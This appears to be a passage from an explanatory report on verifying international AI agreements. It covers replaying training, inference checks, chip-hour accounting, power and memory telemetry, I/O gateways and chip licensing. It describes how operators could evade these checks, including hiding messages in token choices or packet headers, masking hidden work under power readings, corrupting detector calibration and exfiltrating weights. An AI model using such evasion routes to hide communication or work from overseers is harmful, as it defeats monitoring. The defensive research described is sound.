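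3. The auditor picks a step at random. The developer loads the stored weights and repeats that step on its own GPUs.
4. A proof program checks that the repeated values match the published hashes, and that a random sample of the calculations is correct. The auditor receives only the resulting zero-knowledge proof.

This costs much less than proving a whole run, because the proof program checks the GPUs' results instead of repeating all their work. It would also cover the rounded arithmetic that GPUs use, which earlier systems replace with whole numbers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their scheme would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. They contrast this with an earlier estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000.

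That comparison needs some caution because nobody has built the system. The estimate of 2 to 10 percent excludes the overhead of generating the proofs. Most of the estimate is the overhead of making GPUs give repeatable results, based on measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model and eight H100s. Large runs often split individual layers across several GPUs, and the available settings for making that repeatable reduce communication speed between GPUs by 64 to 89 percent. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose custom software to avoid the slowdown.

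Storage limits which steps an auditor can choose. One copy of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps requires 81 terabytes, and keeping a million would require 810 petabytes. For older steps, the developer would have to replay training from a saved checkpoint up to the chosen step, which works only if the replay is exact.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working demonstration is possible in about 36 months, and list 13 open problems. Their scheme does not yet cover training with reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Many leading models use at least one of these. Ansari rated proof of training as still requiring research, and that rating still holds because the scheme has so many open problems.

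### Why identical runs give different answers

A verifier could check a model's answers by giving a trusted copy the same prompts and comparing the responses. The responses often differ even when the provider is honest. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter model. The model was set to output its most likely token at every step, yet it produced 80 different answers.

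The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 again gives 1,000. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A GPU splits long sums among many small units and combines the partial results. The order in which it adds the numbers depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chip is processing together. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token may then differ.

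A dishonest provider could therefore run a cheaper model and blame the different answers on rounding. Quality does vary between providers. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI compared companies serving its Kimi K2 model, some were only 61 to 72 percent similar to its own version in how the model used software tools.

### Checking answers with a shared seed

Models usually choose among likely tokens at random, which makes comparison harder still. In a common method, the software adds random noise to each token's score and picks the highest total:

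total score = model's score + temperature × noise

The temperature setting controls how much the noise affects the output. The noise comes from a random number generator that starts from a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can recreate it exactly. Any remaining difference must come from the model's own scores.

Karvonen and colleagues use this in **Token-DiFR**. The verifier feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model, which can process all the tokens at once. This is typically three to five times faster than generating the answer token by token. At each position, the verifier subtracts the total score of the provider's token from the highest total. If "rain" scores 8.31 and the provider chose "snow" at 8.29, the gap is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If "snow" scores only 5.10, rounding is a poor explanation. The verifier averages the gaps over many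 tokens and compares this average with those from setups it knows to be honest.

Tests of the method used three models with 8 billion to 30 billion parameters and about a million tokens from each of nine setups per model. Some setups differed only in their chips or software, and others had a deliberate fault. More than 98 percent of tokens typically matched between provider and verifier. With 300 tokens, the method could reliably detect weights compressed to 4 bits, a common way to cut costs. Detecting milder compression, which affected only the model's working memory of the conversation, took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

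Token-DiFR is harder to fool than a simpler check that measures only how likely the trusted model was to choose each token. A provider running a compressed model can adjust its sampling temperature until its answers look normal on average. After this adjustment, Token-DiFR still detected the compression, but the simpler check did little better than chance.

Mixed hardware weakened the results. For the 30-billion-parameter model, the basic method could not reliably detect a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when honest providers might use either A100s or H200s. It did work when the verifier used the same setup as the provider, and other ways of combining the scores also helped. One software package differed so much from the others, even when run honestly, that Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. Someone has to decide how much variation counts as honest, and allowing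 more makes cheating easier.

A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed copies of the model's internal values and can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens. But it does not show that the model wrote the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) explains that a provider could write any text, run the model over it afterwards and submit matching values. If the verifier fixes the seed in advance, Token-DiFR can detect this because it tests each choice of token against the seed.

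Checking a small sample is enough to catch a provider that cheats regularly. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 1 percent of its answers, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include some of those answers, about ten on average. Each answer has to be long enough for the test to work. Re-running 1 percent of all answers would add well under 1 percent to the cost of inference, because checking an answer is faster than generating it.

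### Exact matches

A verifier may not have to tolerate rounding differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that common inference software gives exactly the same results if the model, software, type of chip and number of requests processed together stay the same. Results from two A100s at different cloud companies matched to the last bit. The exception was some software for compressed models, in which parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finish.

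The provider therefore needs to record only one changing number, how many requests it processed together. The verifier can then recreate the same conditions and require an exact match. Earlier work removed the effect of that number but reduced the chip's output by about 20 percent. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, says its newer software removes the effect with little slowdown.

Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor, so a verifier would not need to own the same chips as the provider. This could help a country that cannot buy them. So far the program has reproduced one full pass through a model with 4 billion parameters, along with many tests of individual parts.

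Exact matching matters most when a provider deliberately exploits the tolerance, for instance to hide messages in its choice of words. The rounding can sometimes also reveal that a provider processed more requests together than it declared. With prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, however, the number of requests did not change how the chip processed the prompt, so the result could not reveal a false count.

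### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What a successful check shows | Extra computing | What the verifier sees | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The stated calculation gives the stated result | Roughly 1,000 times the original for fine-tuning | Proof and commitments, usually also the procedure | The mathematics and the proof software |
| Replaying training | The sampled intervals fit the records | The share replayed, plus storage and the cost of exact results | Weights, data and code | The replay machines and the records |
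| Re-running answers | The sampled answers fit the declared model | The share re-run | Weights, prompts and answers | The machines that re-run them |

Only zero-knowledge proofs let a developer keep its model secret from the machine that does the checking. The other methods could protect secrets by putting the trusted machines in a sealed room that sends out only a pass or a fail. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, makes such isolated machines its tentative first choice and zero-knowledge proofs its alternative if they mature. That order makes sense for now, because a verifier could re-run hundreds of jobs with the computation needed to prove one.

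Two other cryptographic methods, homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation, protect secrets but are poor substitutes for a proof. With homomorphic encryption, a server could use a cheaper model than the customer paid for and return an encrypted answer that looks like a genuine one. In multi-party computation, several parties split the data so that none of them sees all of it. The versions that need less computation assume that everyone follows the instructions. Stronger versions let the participants detect cheating, but they don't give a regulator who wasn't involved any evidence of what a developer's chips did in the past.

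A developer could also pass every check on its declared work while running an undeclared job, so the verifier needs a separate way to find out what else the machines were doing.

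## How could an outsider check that a data centre ran only what it declared?

Even if an inspector re-runs a sample of a data centre's answers and they all match the declared model, the developer could still have used a third of its chips to train an undeclared one. To rule this out, the inspector has to establish that the declarations cover all the work the chips did.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the task of verifying a rule on large-scale AI into four claims, all of which have to be true:

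- The developer did the work it declared.
- The declared work follows the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- Nobody has an undeclared data centre, or a scattered collection of chips, big enough to break the rules.

Inspectors can test whether declarations are accurate by replaying training and re-running a model's answers. Location checks and chip registries help find undeclared chips. Showing that a known data centre ran nothing undeclared is harder, because the inspector has to rule out every other use of machines that someone else controls.

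A cheater needs to get only one false claim past the checks, so the system is about as strong as its weakest check. Small violations can also add up, for instance if a developer trains a model partly on unreported chip time and partly on hidden chips. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold for each check at half the overall limit. They consider only activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, since smaller jobs could fall within the margins of error.

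### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. In principle, each could test all four claims without the others.

| Layer | Evidence it uses | What it could catch if other layers failed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | A hidden job that looks normal from outside the chip | The owner or manufacturer may have compromised the chip |
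| Network taps | Data passing between machines | A hidden job on chips that sign false reports | Enormous data volumes, often encrypted |
| Analogue sensors | Power draw, heat or electromagnetic signals | A hidden job on chips with no trustworthy reports or readable traffic | Imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who come forward | Hidden sites, or tampering with the inspectors' devices | A violation may involve only a few loyal people |
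| Interviews | Inconsistent answers from staff | A cover-up by people who would not come forward | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Violations by a state that refuses to cooperate | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Chips can give the clearest view of their own work, but an owner could falsify it using the key-extraction attacks described earlier. Replacing insecure chips would be expensive; Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors can instead be added to existing machines and designed to put security ahead of speed. A precise system might need one device per chip, though one per rack would be enough if inspectors accepted wider margins of error.

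A whistleblower programme could help inspectors find undeclared work. It could let employees see some of what their employer had declared, guarantee them regular meetings with inspectors and reward accurate reports. Many people at a large developer could notice a violation. Published contributor lists name 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. A secret project could use far fewer people, and the number needed will fall further as AI does more of the engineering.

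Staff can also expose attacks on the technical layers, because someone has to open the chip or move the sensor. However, the six layers are not fully independent, because a government that can intimidate its engineers weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

### Accounting for chip-hours

**Chip-hour accounting** can limit hidden work without finding it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and an inspector checks that the register is correct. The inspector then subtracts the verified chip-hours from the total available. If the remainder is too small for a violation, the inspector doesn't need to know what the chips were doing in that time.

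The 16,000 chips from the first section, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, provide about 140 million chip-hours a year. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 7 million of them, or 5 percent, so the inspector has to account for more than 95 percent of the chip-hours to rule out a hidden run of that size. At a site with 160,000 such chips, the figure is 99.5 percent, so the margin for error is smallest at the largest data centres, which matter most.

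Chips also sit idle when they break, wait for data or have no customers. Those hours count as unexplained unless the inspector can confirm that the chips were idle.

The operator can also exaggerate how much computing its declared work required. Baker and colleagues describe how it could declare the same job twice, submit a program containing calculations that it never ran, or claim that a large model produced answers that it had obtained with less computing. Inspectors could look for duplicates, search the code for useless steps and ask for the values inside the model as well as its answers.

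An outsider also needs to know how long an efficient version of each job should take. Suppose honest training runs reach 35 to 45 percent of a chip's peak speed. An operator that achieved 45 percent but declared 35 would free 22 percent of its declared hours for other work, several times what the violation in the example requires. Baker and colleagues list estimating a job's best achievable speed as an open problem.

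### What the power supply reveals

An inspector might use electricity to check the accounts, since every operation consumes some. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect power meter would fail to rule out. They start from a simple relationship:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter shows only the power. On an NVIDIA A100, the energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because some number formats take much more energy than others. Even in one 16-bit format it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, partly because multiplying zeros takes less energy than multiplying other numbers. A cheat can run the declared work with as little energy as possible, let the inspector assume that it took much more, and use the difference for hidden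 work.

Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared 16-bit work occupies. The hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, cannot exceed either of two limits:

energy limit = *h* × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26

capacity limit = 2 × (1 − *h*)

Here a hidden 8-bit operation uses 0.51 picojoules, and 0.26 is the margin left by uncertain overheads such as idle power. The 2 appears because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. More declared work makes hidden operations harder to detect but leaves less time for them. The worst case is *h* = 0.42, where both limits are 1.16. The meter reading would then be consistent with more hidden operations than the chip could have performed in the whole period at its 16-bit speed.

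That is an upper limit, and a cheat might not be able to reach it, but Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 of the chip's capacity. When the inspector could impose further restrictions, including re-running the declared work under the conditions observed, the upper limit fell to 0.059. If that limit held for 16,000 H100s over a year, the hidden work could reach about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times the EU's threshold. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place, which the inspector has to check in another way.

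Power draw may better reveal what kind of work a chip is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to permitted activity, which was inference (answering prompts) and sitting idle, so it could flag anything that looked different without needing examples of cheating. He then hid 188 bursts of training, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, among ordinary inference. The detector caught all of them, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

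Workload classifiers can miss disguises they were not trained on. Ansari had found no systematic tests of this, but Kimpson cites two from 2026. In those tests, the classifiers remained effective against most disguises, but one detected only 43 percent of cases in which the operator used a diluted form of LoRA fine-tuning.

His own result is promising but comes from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters. He didn't test the detector against an operator who studies it and adjusts the disguise. One alarm is too few to estimate the alarm rate reliably. If each chip did produce one every 8.8 hours, a site with 16,000 chips would produce about 1,800 alarms an hour.

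The operator could also corrupt the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the detector missed every sample from one run that mixed training with inference. It raised no extra alarms that might have warned the inspector. An inspector who tested the detector with an ordinary training job would not have found the problem, because the detector still recognised undisguised training.

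### Checking what is in memory

A hidden training run also needs memory. The weights of a 400-billion-parameter model would fill ten 80-gigabyte chips, and training needs room for other values too. An inspector who knows what is in a cluster's memory can therefore rule out a large undeclared model at that moment.

Scher and Thiergart describe how a secure processor attached to each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Baker and colleagues instead suggest using network devices to upload enough random data to fill most of the cluster's memory, then retrieve it. Random data cannot be compressed, so a cluster that also held a large hidden model would have to store some of the data elsewhere.

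A time limit can expose data that is stored elsewhere when it should be in a chip's own memory. Suppose a chip can read its own memory at a terabyte a second but outside storage at only 100 gigabytes a second. Reading 80 gigabytes would take 0.08 seconds from its own memory and 0.8 seconds from outside storage. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, tested a check of this kind, in which the GPU hashes the data and the delay indicates where it is stored.

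Monfared and colleagues also tested timed puzzles that keep different parts of a GPU busy, such as searching for a number with a particular kind of hash or multiplying large matrices. A GPU busy with a hidden job should finish them late. They describe their measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. Some puzzles use considerable power, and all of them take GPU time away from paying work.

An operator with advance warning could save a hidden job to disk, pass the memory check and then reload the job. The checks would therefore have to be unannounced. They would also have to cover the whole cluster at once, because otherwise the operator could move the hidden job from chip to chip.

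### Recording everything that enters and leaves

A hidden job is much less useful if its results cannot leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every data line between a data centre and the outside world. They build on an earlier proposal by Harack and co-authors for "digital perimeters" that commit to a cluster's traffic. For a data centre that answers users' requests, the process would work like this:

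1. Each packet of data passes through the gateway after the data centre has removed the encryption that protected it on the internet. Outgoing packets pass through before encryption.
2. A device called a warden overwrites the parts of the packet's header that a sender can choose freely, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.
3. A processor hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the inspector.
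4. The operator stores the full contents.
5. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes. The operator sends the matching prompts and answers to a closed verification facility.
6. Machines in the facility re-run the model, rebuild the packets and compare their hash with the recorded one.

The warden is necessary because headers can carry hidden messages. Each internet connection has a port number, for example, and a sender can communicate one bit by choosing 5000 or 5001. At 1,000 connections a second, this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. Small variations in packet timing can also carry messages.

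The closed facility lets the inspector test the answers without reading them. Baker and colleagues describe how the two sides could share control of it. The inspector would supply and operate the computers, so that it could trust the results. To prevent leaks, the operator would control the room around them, block radio signals, search people on their way out and limit how much information left.

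### Removing the need for a trusted processor

Neither side would want to rely on a gateway processor supplied by the other, because it could contain a hidden flaw. Cankaya and colleagues address this by letting each side watch the other's equipment through optical splitters. A splitter sends part of the light in a fibre down a second fibre, and has no software or processor that anyone could reprogram.

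The inspector relies on the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter on its outgoing line gives the operator a copy of everything the inspector receives, so the operator can recompute the hashes and confirm that the line carries nothing else. The processor might still leak secrets through the timing of its messages, so the messages pass through an operator-controlled device that evens out the gaps between them. Another splitter lets the inspector's processor confirm that this device hasn't changed the hashes. Optical isolators, which let light through in one direction only, stop the operator from interfering with the inspector's line.

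The warden also needs random numbers to put in the headers. Fixed or predictable values would let outsiders hijack connections, while values chosen by one side could contain hidden messages. The two sides therefore produce them together by a **coin-flip protocol**:

1. Each side's device picks a secret random number and commits to it.
2. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers.
3. They compare the numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101.

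If at least one side picks its number at random, the result is random. The commitments prevent either side from changing its number after seeing the other's. The devices can prepare long lists of results in advance, so packets don't have to wait. Both sides can use the splitters to check that the warden used the right results.

### What the gateway would cost

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts. It could consist of one AI server, one gateway built from reprogrammable chips and one server for checking.

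At full scale, the operator would need a lot of storage. A data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, might send 200 bytes per token, including the usual formatting. That is 40 gigabytes a second, or about 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the price of such a data centre. Compressing the data or sending several tokens together would greatly reduce the storage needed. The cost estimate doesn't include the verification facility's staff, guards and computers.

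Each hash should cover enough packets to keep their contents secret, but few enough to check quickly. If a hash covered a whole month of traffic, checking it would mean re-running a month of work. If it covered one packet with one token, the inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one the operator had sent. Hashing 100 packets together would make such guessing infeasible while keeping each check short.

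The gateway is still a design. A software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, whereas the data centre in the example would send about 320,000. Hardware could probably keep up. Other researchers have built wardens that process 100,000 megabits a second, and several could work side by side. The German stock exchange already uses dozens of similar network taps to record when trades occur. But nobody has shown that the parts work together, or let skilled attackers try to defeat them.

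### How many records to check

The inspector doesn't have to check every hash. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the inspector picks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The calculation is the same as for recalling a random sample of chips. If 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 checks give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, and about 4,600 give 99 percent. The total number of records makes no difference, so a data centre ten times as busy needs the same number of checks.

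These figures are more reassuring about an operator that regularly runs an undeclared service than about a single large leak. In the example above, 0.1 percent of a year's traffic is 1.26 petabytes, enough for more than 1,000 copies of a one-terabyte model. One copy would be less than a millionth of the year's traffic, so the inspector would need about 4 million checks for a 96 percent chance of noticing it. The inspector would therefore have to combine random sampling with tests that run on every record.

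The formula also assumes that a check always recognises a false record. If replay tolerates rounding differences, some false records will pass.

### What could still get out

That tolerance is the gateway's largest known leak, because an operator can use it to hide messages in the model's choice of words. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could escape this way even with replay checks. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the operator manipulates every answer, and exact replay could prevent most of the leakage.

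Other leaks are much smaller. An operator could pretend a machine had failed partway through an answer and use the stopping point as a signal. At normal failure rates, this signal would carry only about 1,000 bits a day. But a few bits may be enough if a hidden job only has to report whether a weapon design works.

The gateway also depends on physical security, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others. Someone has to ensure that the building has no secret cable or radio transmitter and that nobody carries a disk out. They also exclude hidden data centres, the question of whether declared work is lawful, and the details of how the facility would re-run a job. Someone could still hide messages in incoming prompts.

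Their design concentrates on data centres that serve users. At a site that trains models, the main output is the finished weights, and confirming where they came from would require replaying parts of the training. Taps on the lines between servers could show more of what happened inside. Baker and colleagues estimate that the traffic at each tap would be about 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in 10 seconds, so the taps could record only samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program.

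### How ready the tools are

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research and development. They thought one type of secure processor could be designed and tested in less than two years, then added to existing chips. Physical inspections could begin immediately if states allowed them, but a computing facility that both sides trusted would be "a tall order".

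Baker and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025. They thought whistleblower programmes and interviews would need little preparation, but cheats could probably get around the technical layers until research had advanced considerably. Most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work. They cite $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure hardware devices and a further $2 million to $10 million expected for related work in 2025, a total smaller than the cost of the hard drives for one large gateway.

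Cankaya and colleagues expect to need a few months, which is compatible with these longer estimates because it covers only a demonstration. Baker and colleagues would run early pilots, then have the best available experts attempt attacks, and only then manufacture devices in quantity. A treaty partner would have little reason to trust a gateway that hadn't been through all three stages.

Demand for verification depends on whether governments want agreements that need checking. When an interviewer asked JD Vance, the American vice-president, about pausing dangerous AI development in May 2025, he said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well. Verification is meant to address that worry, but both governments would have to admit inspectors or their devices.

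Baker and colleagues mention one pilot of a related tool. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, worked with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined to run safety tests using confidential computing. The pilot tested a declared model, which is a different task from finding undeclared work.

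## Could chips enforce limits on their own use?

Location checks, signed reports and network taps produce evidence that somebody then has to act on. A smuggled chip that fails a location check keeps computing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could also enforce a rule, for example by stopping when their licence runs out. The paper grew out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy.

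### Metering

A chip that enforces a limit on its use needs a meter. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its links. Kulp and co-authors at RAND, an American research institute, suggested adding logic to compare these counts with a maximum set by a licence. This would be the cheapest kind of meter to build because it uses existing circuits. Ansari also considers it the weakest against cheating. NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so an owner who installed altered firmware might be able to report a false count.

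Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposes measuring a chip's use by counting clock cycles, the ticks that pace its circuits. All AI chips can count these cycles, and the count corresponds closely to the time a chip has been in use. Most chips probably also have several clocks, so a mismatch between them could reveal tampering. But the count doesn't distinguish between training a model and answering users.

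Petrie's sample licence allows one chip 10¹⁵ cycles, which last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The 16,000 chips from the first section would perform about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time, so they would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ during their third licence. A regulator could stop the run by withholding the third set of licences. But it would have to add up the licences of every chip the developer used, because each chip's meter counts only that chip's cycles.

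### One licence cycle

**Offline licensing** makes a chip depend on permission that has to be renewed. It is called offline because the chip doesn't need an internet connection. Its owner can carry the messages by any route, including email from another machine. In the version that Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes, one cycle works like this:

1. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero, so it cannot compute.
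2. It generates a random number, which the owner sends to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs the number together with an allowance, and the owner passes this licence back to the chip.
4. The chip checks the signature with the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. It also checks that the number is the one it issued.
5. If both checks pass, the chip adds the allowance to its counter and starts work. The counter falls by one for each operation.
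6. When the counter reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The random number prevents the owner from using a licence twice. Petrie estimates that even after 36 trillion licences, a new 128-bit number would have about a 1 in 10²⁵ chance of matching one already licensed.

The chip stops unless somebody renews its permission to run, because an order to switch off might never arrive. For example, a smuggler could keep the chip offline in a room shielded from signals.

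In the RAND scheme, as Ansari describes it, a GPU whose licence has expired keeps running, but at 1 percent of its normal performance. The 16,000 chips would then need about five years, instead of 18 days, to perform 10²⁵ operations. The scheme resembles Intel On Demand, a commercial product in which a licence unlocks features already built into a processor. The American think tank CNAS (2024) notes that some companies already use operating licences for hardware.

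### What a firmware update could do

Petrie's 2024 design would add licensing to chips that customers already own. It needs a chip that runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer, prevents rollback to older versions and has some memory that the owner can't rewrite. NVIDIA's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months to develop and a more robust version six months. He thought the design would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA introduced in 2021, because the firmware would not have to detect what kind of work the chip was doing.

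In this design, the authority issues numbered licences in advance, and the chip accepts one only if its number is higher than that of any licence already used. The chip doesn't need to supply a random number. It could record the last number by blowing tiny fuses, which nobody can restore, but there may be only tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If a chip had 100 and used one per licence, each licence would have to last 18 days to cover five years. A stolen chip could therefore run for up to 18 days, or longer if the thief also had unused licences.

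Owners could also stockpile licences in case the authority later refused to issue more. Petrie suggests that before issuing new licences, regulators ask for a signed report showing that the chip has used its earlier ones.

The firmware is another weak point. If the manufacturer ever signs a version with a serious flaw, owners can exploit it indefinitely on any chip that still accepts that version. An owner might also interfere with the wires that carry the meter's signals. The chip could compare several readings and cancel its remaining allowance if they differed, but Petrie accepts that physical tampering is hard to prevent in general. He relies partly on the difficulty of repeating a delicate attack on thousands of chips.

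### Ten thousand small locks

His 2025 design makes that difficulty much greater. Each chip would have thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, instead of one licence check. Each would run its own licence cycle and control a minor but necessary part of the chip, such as some addition circuits or a switch that routes data. If a block had no allowance, its part would stop and the chip's results would be wrong.

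Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures, which takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, and with some room for the rest, Petrie arrives at 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would add about 0.5 percent. They would take up little space, although fitting them into a crowded chip could complicate its layout.

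Attackers here would have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits beside them, whereas in computer security they normally have the advantage of needing to find only one weakness. Stealing a secret from the chip wouldn't help them, since the main design stores only a public key. Attestation, by contrast, fails if someone extracts the chip's private key.

Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Such a project could try to edit the circuits with an ion beam, but according to Petrie, most common ion beam tools are too coarse for the smallest features on current AI chips. Even if each edit took only a minute, changing 10,000 blocks would take almost a week per chip.

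Other attacks would not require defeating each block separately. A programmer might find a way to run useful work on circuits that no block controls, so auditors would have to check the layout for such paths. A manufacturer could add a back door to every chip, which auditors might find by taking apart a sample. A mistake in the design would appear in every copy of a block, so Petrie would mix several designs, including some with different signature methods and some that use no cryptography. Nobody has built a chip with these blocks, so his case for their security rests on an analysis of possible attacks rather than on tests.

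### Limiting the links between chips

A regulator could instead let chips run freely but prevent their owner from combining too many of them. A small group of chips with fast internal links is much less useful for training a large model if its links to other groups are slow.

Ansari describes a version called the **Fixed Set**, which Kulp and co-authors proposed. Chips in an authorised group would communicate with each other at full speed, but their links to all other chips would be restricted. An earlier idea, from a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security, limited communication with chips outside the group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. At that speed, sending one set of updates for a 400-billion-parameter model, which is 800 gigabytes, over a single link would take more than 13 minutes.

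O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting the connections between components, which could confirm how a cluster is put together and limit how many chips can join it. A chip without the right keys could not take part, so the cluster would need some way to admit a replacement when a chip failed.

The H100 already has fast links within a group, but the restriction on links outside the group does not exist. Ansari rates this restriction as speculative when built into chips, and found no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while allowing legitimate scientific computing. Developers are also learning to train models over slow connections, which would weaken any such limit.

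rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a way to get these functions adopted. It would certify chips that had mechanisms such as fixed sets or offline licensing, and extend export controls only for chips that were less secure. Manufacturers would then have a commercial reason to build them.

### A guard beside the chip

A **guarantee processor** could apply more detailed rules than licences and link limits do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) describes this approach, known as FlexHEG. Each AI chip and its memory would be sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a guarantee processor, which would sit between the chip and the outside world and could inspect all data and instructions passing in either direction.

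This position would let the guarantee processor do several jobs that otherwise need separate devices. It could count operations, sign records of training and encrypt data so that only the intended recipient could read it. Its firmware could also block work that broke a rule. For example, the guarantee processors in a cluster could add up the operations spent on one model and stop the run at 10²⁵ FLOP, which a meter on a single chip cannot do.

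An earlier document, *flex HEGs memo* (2024), set two requirements. Bypassing the check without permanently disabling the device must be technically infeasible, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. Ansari explains that sensors in the enclosure would meet the first requirement by detecting an intrusion, erasing the secret keys and blowing fuses that disable the chip. This is a higher standard than tamper evidence, which he considers sufficient. The second requirement makes the design more useful as AI changes, but also gives great power to whoever can change the rules.

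According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor must be fast enough to carry out the checks and must withstand attacks that get through the enclosure. The processor also needs a source of random numbers and a reliable clock, since an owner who could turn the clock back could keep using a licence after it expires.

A single enclosed processor is easier to protect than thousands of circuits spread across a chip, but an attacker who compromises it defeats the whole system. One expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every hardware security module they had managed to obtain. This is discouraging because these modules are built specifically to protect keys. Ansari adds that nobody has worked out how much an AI chip would slow down if all its traffic passed through a guarantee processor.

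Petrie and his co-authors are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. They think a high standard of physical security could take several years to achieve.

### What exists and how long the rest would take

| Mechanism | What already exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Counters on the H100 | Protection against an owner who wants a false count |
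| Expiring licences | Signed firmware; licences for features of other processors | A licence check in AI chips |
| Limits on links | Fast links within a group of chips | A restriction on links outside the group |
| Security blocks | Compact circuits for signatures and random numbers | A chip that contains the blocks |
| Guarantee processor | Open designs for secure processors | A processor fast enough for the job, and a proven enclosure |

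Ansari cites an assessment by Barnett and co-authors that on-chip mechanisms have low technological readiness because no working prototypes exist. Location checks are further ahead. Transformer reported that researchers have demonstrated them on H100s.

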